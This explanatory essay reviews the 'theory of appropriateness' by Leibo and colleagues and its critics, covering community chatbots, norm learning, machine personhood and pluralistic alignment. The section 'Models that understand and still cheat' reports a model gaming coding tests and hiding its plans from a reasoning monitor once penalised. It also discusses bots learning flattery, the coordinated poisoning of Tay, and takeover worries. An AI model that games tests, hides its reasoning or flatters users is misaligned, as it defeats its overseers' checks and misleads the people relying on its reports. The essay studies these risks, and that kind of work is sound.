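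Communities can also adapt a model in ways its maker would never endorse. The paper's example is an extremist social network that instructs its chatbot to deny the Holocaust. Leibo and colleagues say that whether the maker should prevent this depends on the law and the circumstances, and that a powerful company that blocks a community's choices may itself be acting inappropriately. They suggest involving the affected groups in writing a policy, and expect the problem to occupy people "for a long time to come".

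This leaves a large gap in the proposal, because the division of labour depends on knowing which safeguards are fundamental and which a community may change. The theory makes the two hard to distinguish, since it treats moral claims as expressions of what some community approves of. Policies can also be hard to enforce in practice. A company that runs the model on its own computers can cut off a customer, but it has little power to enforce a policy once it has released the weights for anyone to download.

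### Learning from approval and disapproval

Norms change, so Leibo and colleagues want community bots to keep learning after release. They call sanctioning a "universal API", an interface that both people and machines can use. A disapproval button alone would be too crude, so the bot should also learn from the tone of people's replies, from users who abandon a conversation, and from records of what got members banned. Most importantly, it should learn by watching people correct each other, so it does not have to make every mistake itself.

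An AI system that learns norms from its users can be taught bad ones. In 2016, a group of users coordinated to train Tay, a Microsoft chatbot, to write offensive messages. "A theory of appropriateness" argues that Microsoft could have foreseen this. It proposes checking whether a user is trustworthy before the system learns from them, testing the system against coordinated attacks, and delaying the use of a newly learned norm until it has passed safety checks.

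These are sensible precautions, but they bring back some of the central control that the proposal was meant to reduce. Someone has to decide which users to trust and which norms pass the checks. On a forum, experienced moderators can do this. It is much less clear who speaks for the community when a chatbot is open to the public, and the users who trained Tay were expressing approval and disapproval like everyone else.

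Another danger is that nobody will teach the bot. Everyone in a forum benefits from a well-trained bot, so each member has a reason to leave the work to others. Leibo and colleagues reply that people who correct bad behaviour also show that they belong to the group and deserve its trust, which gives them some reason to do it. People could also move to communities whose bots they like, although Leibo and colleagues doubt that many would leave their friends for this. They suggest learning from communities that work well, such as Wikipedia, but do not specify how the institution should be designed. Free riding also weakens their assumption that the people who train a bot will be representative of those who use it, because the members who take the trouble to correct a bot are probably not typical.

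*Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) tested, in a simplified case, whether current LLMs can learn norms in this way. Gillian Hadfield, who influenced the 2024 paper, is a co-author. The researchers had LLM agents discuss difficult exam questions in a group with a secret rule, such as replacing the word "because" with "brimble". A newcomer that broke the rule got only "No response." from the others, while one that followed it could read their reasoning, which improved its own answers. The rules were deliberately silly so that no agent could know them from its training.

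Newcomers with only a record of the last ten debates largely failed to follow the rules, even when they ran on a leading model, Claude Sonnet. They did much better when the researchers added a component that rewrote each draft to fit the group's norms, but success still varied greatly with the type of rule and the model. In another experiment, the established agents also had habits that nobody enforced, such as using the invented word "velmish". As newcomers got better at following the real rule, they copied more of these habits, and they kept copying them even when the researchers penalised them for it.

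An actor that completes patterns might well behave like this, because it treats every habit it observes as a precedent. These agents were bad at telling norms from mere conventions, a distinction the theory of appropriateness depends on. A moderation bot with the same problem might punish new members for not sharing the regulars' verbal tics. However, the test was hard, because silence conveys much less than "we don't say that here" and the agents had to learn from text in their prompts, whereas Leibo and colleagues would also train a community's norms into the model's weights.

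### Machines that sanction people and each other

Machines can also express approval or disapproval of what people do. An artificial teacher might tell a disruptive child to be quiet, and a chatbot's refusal can already feel like a reprimand. Leibo and colleagues think people could learn norms this way. Although they otherwise set aside companion chatbots, they suggest that these should lightly rebuke a user whose extremist jokes are becoming serious, because ignoring or imitating the jokes might make them seem normal.

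The difficulty is deciding who chooses what AI systems should disapprove of. A government could order every chatbot to correct impolite citizens. "A theory of appropriateness" calls this "relatively dystopian", but acknowledges that other societies might disagree and that democracies already run campaigns to change norms, such as those against smoking. It leaves how to make such interference harder for future work.

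People may also hold machines to a different standard from humans in the same role. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) used the dictator game, in which one player divides a sum of money and the other has no say. Participants rated most divisions as less appropriate when an LLM made them on a person's behalf than when a human did. An AI system that learned what is appropriate only by watching people would miss this difference.

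According to "A theory of appropriateness", machines that talk mostly to one another could develop their own norms. This requires only that the machines copy norms imperfectly and that some versions spread better than others. The machines might punish each other by withholding data, computing power or network access. The authors warn that such norms could drift away from human values if people had no way to sanction the machines. However, the authors think a separate machine society is unlikely on Earth, where human institutions are well established, and expect a mixture of human and artificial participants.

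Enforcement among AI agents has the same free-rider problem as a community bot. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) describes competing LLM agents that can report each other's violations, with removal as the penalty. Reports were voluntary and sparse, so many violations could go unpunished. The paper suggests requiring agents to review one another occasionally, or giving small rewards for accurate reports.

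The Concordia contest offers broader evidence on how well LLM agents cooperate in mixed-motive situations, where the participants' interests partly conflict. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025), which Vezhnevets and Leibo co-wrote, reports the results. Twenty-five teams submitted agents in 2024. The agents had to agree on a pub with friends, haggle over fruit, decide whether to join a strike, negotiate an alliance between villages, and play cooperation games on a reality show. Every agent ran on the same small LLM, Gemma 2 9B, and the teams wrote only the code around it.

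The final evaluation used 14 scenarios that the teams had not seen. In some, the agent being tested controlled most of the characters, which showed whether it could keep cooperating when a minority behaved differently. In others, the agent was in the minority and had to adapt to the conventions of the rest.

The average agent scored about 0.43 on a scale from 0 (worst possible) to 1 (best). Only five agents did significantly better than a simple baseline the organisers called the "rational agent". Scenarios that required agents to follow conventions, discourage antisocial behaviour, persuade, negotiate or coordinate each lowered the expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points. The lowest-scoring agents were especially weak at discouraging antisocial behaviour.

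These results fit the later finding that LLM agents have trouble learning norms from exclusion, but they are a poor guide to what the best models can do now. Gemma 2 9B was a small model even in 2024. Several teams also said their agents scored much higher during practice, so some of the poor performance may come from designs that fitted the practice scenarios too closely. The effect of conventions is also hard to isolate, because the organisers describe only one of the five games, the reality show, as requiring agents to follow them.

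### Legal personhood for machines

Withholding data or computing power from an offending machine requires someone who can identify and reach it. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) take up this problem in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*. They mainly argue that personhood is a bundle of rights and responsibilities that societies confer for practical reasons, and that societies can grant some of these without the others. A court could hold an AI system liable without giving it a vote or deciding whether it is conscious. This argument builds directly on the theory of appropriateness, because it defines a person as an entity that it is appropriate for strangers to treat as having certain rights and responsibilities.

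They imagine an AI system that earns enough money to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. If it then causes harm, there may be nobody to sue. Maritime law dealt with a similar problem by letting courts arrest a ship whose owner is out of reach and sell it to pay for the damage. In the same way, a court might seize an AI system's money or stop its software. Other bundles could consist mainly of what people owe to the entity. New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017, and the local Māori people regard it as an ancestor they have a duty to care for. A family might one day feel similarly about an AI system trained on a grandmother's diaries and messages.

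Leibo and colleagues object to the simpler rule of requiring a responsible human owner for every AI system, because owners can die, hide behind shell companies or argue that they could not have foreseen what the system did.

One weakness of the comparison with ships is that AI systems may be harder to sanction. Arresting a ship works because it is valuable, can be in only one place, and usually has an owner who wants it back. An AI system may have little money, and copies of it may be running in other countries. Seizing its funds could compensate a victim, but would be a sanction in the 2024 paper's formal sense only if it made the system less likely to repeat the behavior. The authors want governments to ensure that AI systems can always be sanctioned, which may be much harder than granting them legal status.

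Since personhood in this theory depends on collective recognition, public opinion matters. In *Should AIs be people too*, the Future of Life Institute, whose founder strongly opposes robot rights, cites a June 2026 poll of registered US voters. 77% said that AI should always be treated as a tool under human control, and 11% said that advanced systems should eventually be eligible for "legal rights or personhood". That wording combines rights with personhood, so the answers don't measure support for a status like a ship's, which consists almost entirely of liabilities.

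## The case for appropriateness over alignment, and the replies

The plans for community bots and legal status rest on a claim about what holds a society together. Alignment usually concerns one person and one machine, which should try to do what the person wants. Leibo and colleagues object most when researchers extend this picture to a whole society. The society then appears to have a single deep objective, perhaps a hidden one, and its quarrels appear to be misunderstandings that more information and reflection would resolve.

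Their argument against this has four steps:

1. Some disagreements about values go all the way down. They would remain even if everyone understood everyone else.
2. Societies hold together anyway, through laws, courts, legislatures and a shared sense of what is appropriate. Members of opposing parties can pass a law together without wanting the same things, as long as they follow the rules of the chamber.
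3. A search for values that everyone shares will therefore find very little, or it will end with one group imposing its values on the others.
4. Developers should instead fit AI systems to many communities, under many centres of authority. Every decision about a shared system has winners and losers, and the losers need reasons to stay engaged.

The third step relies on the political philosopher Michael Walzer's distinction between "thick" morality, which includes all of a culture's particular customs, and "thin" morality, which includes only what every culture has in common. In a talk at MIT, Leibo gave the example of wearing hot pink to a funeral, which could make people righteously angry even though the colour harms nobody. People often can't tell which of their own rules are like this, because breaking any of them feels wrong.

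This argument barely affects the original case of one person and one machine, because a system can do what its user intends whether or not humanity has a common purpose. "A theory of appropriateness" also needs something one could reasonably call alignment with a community, since a forum's moderation bot has to follow the forum's norms even when no moderator is watching.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

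Leibo and colleagues see the purest form of the idea of a hidden shared goal in a 2004 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on the dangers of advanced AI. Yudkowsky wanted to keep the builders of the first superintelligent machine from writing their own opinions into it, so he proposed that the machine work out humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", meaning "our wish if we knew more, thought faster" and were more like the people we want to be. The machine should act on that wish only "where our wishes cohere rather than interfere", and cautiously, because it could easily be wrong about what people would want.

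In one of Yudkowsky's thought experiments, religious fundamentalists are about to finish such a machine when they imagine that an atheist had built it first. Each side looks for arguments that would persuade the other not to bias the machine toward its own views, and both hold back. Leibo and colleagues read this as a story about people discovering that they shared a goal. But it could equally describe a truce between people who still disagree about God, which is the kind of arrangement Leibo and colleagues recommend.

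In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) call the assumption behind such proposals the "Axiom of Rational Convergence", which holds that rational people would end up agreeing given enough time and information and freedom from bias and coercion. The title comes from the philosopher Richard Rorty, who compared moral progress to sewing a quilt rather than to getting a clearer view of something "true and deep". The authors also posted a less academic version on LessWrong, a forum where many people share Yudkowsky's concerns. Google DeepMind's publications page lists the piece under 22 April 2025, but both versions carry a disclaimer that the opinions are the authors' own and do not represent Google DeepMind or its safety researchers.

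The authors compare the axiom to Euclid's parallel postulate, which mathematicians can replace to get a different but consistent geometry. This comparison limits what they can conclude, because if the axiom is independent of the rest of AI safety, as they suspect, a researcher can give it up and still study deception or power-seeking as before.

Their evidence against the axiom is that many disagreements survive education, information and time to think. This is a good reason not to count on agreement in practice, but it is weaker evidence about Yudkowsky's idealised conditions, which nobody has observed. Opinion has also converged on some questions, such as slavery, which once had defenders in many societies. The authors could reply that power and institutions did more than argument to end it. They also accept that better information can settle some disagreements, even though they generally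 reject the distinction between fact and opinion. That leaves open how many disputes about values could be settled this way.

In the comments on the LessWrong post, one reader objected that the authors had misunderstood the idea they were criticizing. The reader said that people's values can differ without anything being wrong, and that coherent extrapolated volition is about acting where those values already agree, "not about imposing coherence out of nowhere". An author replied that somebody always has to measure where values agree, and does so from inside a particular culture, so the result may be indistinguishable from an imposition to someone from another culture. This is a strong objection to any attempt to build Yudkowsky's machine, but it also applies to community bots, because someone has to decide what a community's norms are before a bot can follow them.

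Another reader suggested a more modest use for the idea. If two ways of governing AI produce similar levels of cooperation, we could prefer the one whose results people would be happier with in hindsight. The author answered that people cannot coordinate around something they will only know afterwards. But the reader had proposed it only as a way to judge outcomes, and the appropriateness framework would benefit from such a standard, because it recommends healthy institutions but gives little guidance on choosing between two that both keep the peace.

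The authors also borrow a contrast from the blogger Scott Alexander. A "mistake theorist" thinks people disagree because some of them are wrong, while a "conflict theorist" thinks they disagree because their interests or values clash. The authors put much of alignment research in the first group and themselves, with reservations, in the second. A commenter doubted this description of alignment research, because most people who worry about AI accept the orthogonality thesis, which says that any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. Someone who accepts that thesis expects an intelligent machine to disagree with us without being mistaken about anything.

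The author replied that researchers may recognise that human goals differ from an objective morality but still implicitly treat the two as the same. That may be true of some researchers, but claims about unstated assumptions are hard to test. The author added that the theory rejects a strong version of orthogonality, because preferences can change with an actor's social surroundings. That would be reassuring only if those surroundings reliably led machines to care about people.

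### Pluralistic alignment

Many alignment researchers already accept that people's values differ. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) cites work going back to 2020 on the tension between fixed targets for AI and contested values. One result it cites is that the standard method of training on human ratings in effect combines people's preferences by the Borda rule, a voting system in which an option earns points for every rival it beats. The total does not show that two groups liked different answers for different reasons.

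Researchers who work on pluralistic alignment try to do better. Sorensen and colleagues distinguished three aims in 2024, which *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) also adopts:

- An "Overton" pluralist model presents the range of reasonable views on a question.
- A "steerable" model adopts the perspective that a user asks for.
- A "distributional" model varies its answers so that, taken together, they match the spread of opinion in a population.

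Other methods look for a single outcome that many people can accept. In one experiment, people played a small economic game and voted on ways to redistribute the money, and an AI system trained on simulated votes then found a policy that won a majority among new players. In another, an LLM drafted a statement for a group and revised it in response to each member's criticisms. Leibo and colleagues know this field well, since their co-author Raphael Koster led the voting experiment.

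They object that most of this research is about getting one AI system to represent many views. They would rather have many systems and many sources of authority, so that people could choose a system that suits them. They also care less about how to combine preferences than about whether people accept the procedure as legitimate. The difference is smaller than it sounds, because each community could have its own version of a steerable model.

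Some recent work on pluralism also looks beyond individual models. According to *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026), nobody can certify pluralism by examining a model alone. A model may represent diverse values, yet its chat interface and the feedback it collects may still reward it for agreeing with the user. *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (2026) recommends that affected communities help define the criteria for judging AI systems, and that institutions be open to revising those criteria. These positions are close to polycentric governance, and their supporters reached them without giving up the word "alignment".

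### Models that understand and still cheat

In 2024, Leibo and colleagues argued that researchers had developed the concept of alignment for a kind of machine that was never built. Their example is a cleaning robot that should throw away stray candy wrappers but keep stray phones. Training it by reinforcement learning requires a reward function that captures this difference and countless others. An LLM already has the common sense, so its owner can tell it to behave like a human janitor. They concluded that the field's parables about King Midas, who got exactly what he wished for, "now seem unrealistic".

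They were right that LLMs understand what people mean, but their claim that the most powerful systems had not emerged from reinforcement learning was already going out of date. Three months earlier, OpenAI had released its first reasoning model, which relied on reinforcement learning. AI companies have since used this method much more, rewarding models for correct answers or for programs that pass tests.

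In March 2025, OpenAI researchers reported that a model in this kind of training had learned to make coding tests pass without solving the problems, and sometimes wrote down its plan to do so. When they penalised the model for writing down such plans, it often went on cheating but no longer mentioned it. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning can therefore miss the cheating. Models can also sometimes tell when they are being tested, so good behaviour in a test may not carry over to ordinary use.

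Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, has long warned that AI systems could take control from people. He worries, among other things, that training rewards what developers can measure, which may differ from what they want. The coding experiment shows that a model can understand what its developers want and still do something else, though it does not show that a takeover is likely. Many alignment researchers had feared such behavior, as well as machines misunderstanding their instructions.

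Leibo and colleagues could say that a cheating model breaks a norm. They already describe jailbreaks, in which a user tricks a model into ignoring its rules, as inappropriate behaviour, and find this simpler than saying that the model learned the wrong goal. That may be enough to describe a single incident, but a developer who wants to prevent the next one also has to know what the training rewarded.

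Their own plan for community bots could have the same problem. They suggest that developers could turn the approval and disapproval in users' replies into a reward for reinforcement learning. A bot trained this way might learn the community's norms, or it might learn to flatter people and hide its mistakes. To tell which, the community would need some of the methods alignment researchers are developing.

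### Is survival a shared goal?

Leibo and colleagues argue in a footnote to the 2024 paper that even the goal of avoiding human extinction is plainly controversial, although it seems the likeliest candidate for a goal thin enough for everyone to share. They say the argument is really about how to use resources now. Some people want to spend them on preventing a future AI disaster, while others would rather prevent dangerous concentrations of power, care for the sick or protect what they hold sacred. Leibo and colleagues regard concern about extinction as part of the thick morality of one subculture. They write that "toleration is not investment", meaning that the rest of society may tolerate this concern without devoting resources to it.

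The footnote shows that people disagree about priorities, but not that they disagree about whether a machine should be allowed to kill everyone. A taxpayer can oppose a bigger fire brigade and still want laws against arson. Moore and Gottlieb raise this objection in *Appropriateness*, a set of Stanford lecture slides, by asking students whether we could all agree that an AI system should not kill humanity to make paperclips. Such a rule would cover very little, but it could matter more than any of the local norms.

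In the quilt paper, Leibo and colleagues take the arguments about the danger more seriously. They add that preventing extinction is no longer a simple goal once it becomes a policy, because people then have to decide what they are willing to give up today and which parts of human life they most want to preserve. Some cultures rank sacred values above survival. Countries and companies may also refuse to act until others do, or let others pay for safety measures that benefit everyone.

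This is a good argument about politics, and the authors may well be right that alignment researchers have neglected it. But free riding is a problem only when people benefit from the same thing. The authors call a lower risk of extinction a global public good, so they come close to conceding that it is a shared interest, even if people disagree about how to pursue it.

They also distrust the reasoning behind the warnings. Long chains of abstract argument can hide errors and wishful thinking, so outsiders who cannot check them have good reason to be wary. This concern applies more to predictions about superintelligence than to experiments in which a model cheats. It also applies to their own argument, which extends from funeral customs to how future machines should be governed.

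### Who has to be tolerant?

Moore and Gottlieb's slides quote a comment, credited to someone named Violet, that points out "a very big omission" in the theory. She wrote that we can live together without sharing objectives only "so long as we are all aligned on what exactly is appropriate". Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that a community depends on a collectively maintained sense of the appropriate. They replace agreement on goals with agreement on how to behave when goals conflict. This is easier to reach, but it isn't neutral, because someone who thinks blasphemy is wrong everywhere will not see a separate app for blasphemers as a compromise.

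Leibo and colleagues deny that "anything goes". They argue that coexistence often relies on widely accepted procedures and on condemning extreme acts such as war crimes. They describe these as principles that political systems such as liberal democracies defend for practical reasons, not as timeless truths. This argument won't persuade a group that rejects liberal democracy, and Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that societies also use coercion to stay stable. One of their examples is the US government's enforcement of desegregation after Brown v. Board of Education.

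With desegregation, a government imposed some people's values on others, which is what the authors fear alignment would do. Most people today would say the government was right. But because the theory separates what is appropriate from what is good, it can explain how desegregation became the norm more easily than why it should have. One commenter on the LessWrong post liked the image of the quilt but thought that some practices "are just moral atrocities full stop", and would oppose communities that consider them essential rather than compromise with them.

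The case for coexistence is still strong. A single company that chose one morality for a billion users would probably cause more resentment than many institutions that check one another. But this is a practical argument about concentrated power, which people can accept whether or not they believe moral questions have correct answers.

### A machine that needs nobody's approval

Another LessWrong reader expected fully autonomous AI that is faster and smarter than people before 2028, and expected its total thinking power to greatly exceed humanity's by 2035. The reader therefore described talk of making chatbots polite in their contexts as "missing the point rather badly". An author replied that politeness was only today's example. The author argued that inappropriate behaviour can do far more harm as people give AI systems more authority, so the theory covers the same dangers as its rivals.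 The author also agreed that a speculation about the future in the long paper did not really follow from the theory.

The quilt paper proposes to contain power-seeking through institutions. Leibo and colleagues expect some people and machines to seek power, and they doubt that anyone can train the drive out of all of them. They want monitoring, sanctions and many centres of authority to prevent any one group from becoming dominant. They also want feedback mechanisms that grow stronger when a powerful system tries to manipulate the people who correct it. They do not describe how such a mechanism would work, and it would have to be in place before a system became strong enough to ignore it.

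The theory gives one reason to hope that an AI system might keep its habits even after human sanctions stopped working on it, since people keep to habitual norms when nobody is watching. This would help only if training had given the system the right habits. As a commenter on the LessWrong post pointed out, getting an unstoppable machine to follow human norms is not very different from getting it to hold a bare minimum of human values, such as not killing people.

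The same commenter noted that exposure to norms is not enough to make an observer adopt them. Hunters may watch animals follow the customs of their herd without feeling any pressure to do the same. Similarly, a machine could predict human norms very well and still treat them only as facts about humans. The authors might answer that an LLM learns its whole way of acting from human culture, whereas hunters don't learn theirs from the animals they watch. This is their best reply, but it weakens as developers rely more on reinforcement learning.

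Current models may not even identify the norms correctly. In the debate experiment with invented rules, Wynn and colleagues limited newcomers to 200 words and had some established members demonstrate demanding habits, such as writing a sonnet before answering. Children copy fewer pointless actions when copying takes more effort, but the LLM agents did not become more selective. When the strongest model they tested had to work out the norms, accuracy and rule-following both fell by more than half.

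### Reception

Detailed criticism of the theory is scarce. The LessWrong thread appears to contain the most direct exchange about alignment. Several contributors liked the theory even where they disagreed with it, and one called it "a valuable addition to the dialogue around value alignment".

Leibo presented the theory at MIT on 4 March 2025. He called the belief that a society has a shared goal "dangerous" and said it was common among people who study AI risk. He also said his team is interested in risks that arise when people change their behaviour in response to AI. This accounts for some of the disagreement, since Yudkowsky and Christiano are more concerned about what the machines themselves might do. The audience asked how the model works, not about alignment.

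Later in 2025, Leibo took part in a symposium at the Cognitive Science Society's annual conference. The summary, *I Know I Should*, by Leibo, Sydney Levine and colleagues, sets out four accounts of why people follow norms. Levine's is the most direct rival to the theory of appropriateness. It starts from self-interested people who need one another's help, and explains moral rules as shortcuts to agreements that would benefit everyone involved. Levine can therefore still use rational choice to explain how people with conflicting interests live together. Her account also provides a way to criticise a norm, by asking whether everyone it affects would have reason to agree to it. The summary does not record how supporters of the four accounts responded to one another.

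Moore and Gottlieb teach the theory in a Stanford course on moral agency, alongside Hume, Kant and research on cooperation. Their slides present it as something to question, so they teach it out of interest rather than agreement.

Researchers who cite the work mostly borrow one part of it. *Positive Alignment* (2026) draws partly on the quilt paper to recommend local customisation and oversight by many legitimate centres, but presents this as a better kind of alignment. Wynn and colleagues cite the 2026 version of the theory for the narrower point that arbitrary rules are common and help keep a society's norms stable. Like Vezhnevets and co-authors, they have doubts about training AI toward a fixed target, yet they describe aligning AI systems with a community's norms as "a central alignment challenge".
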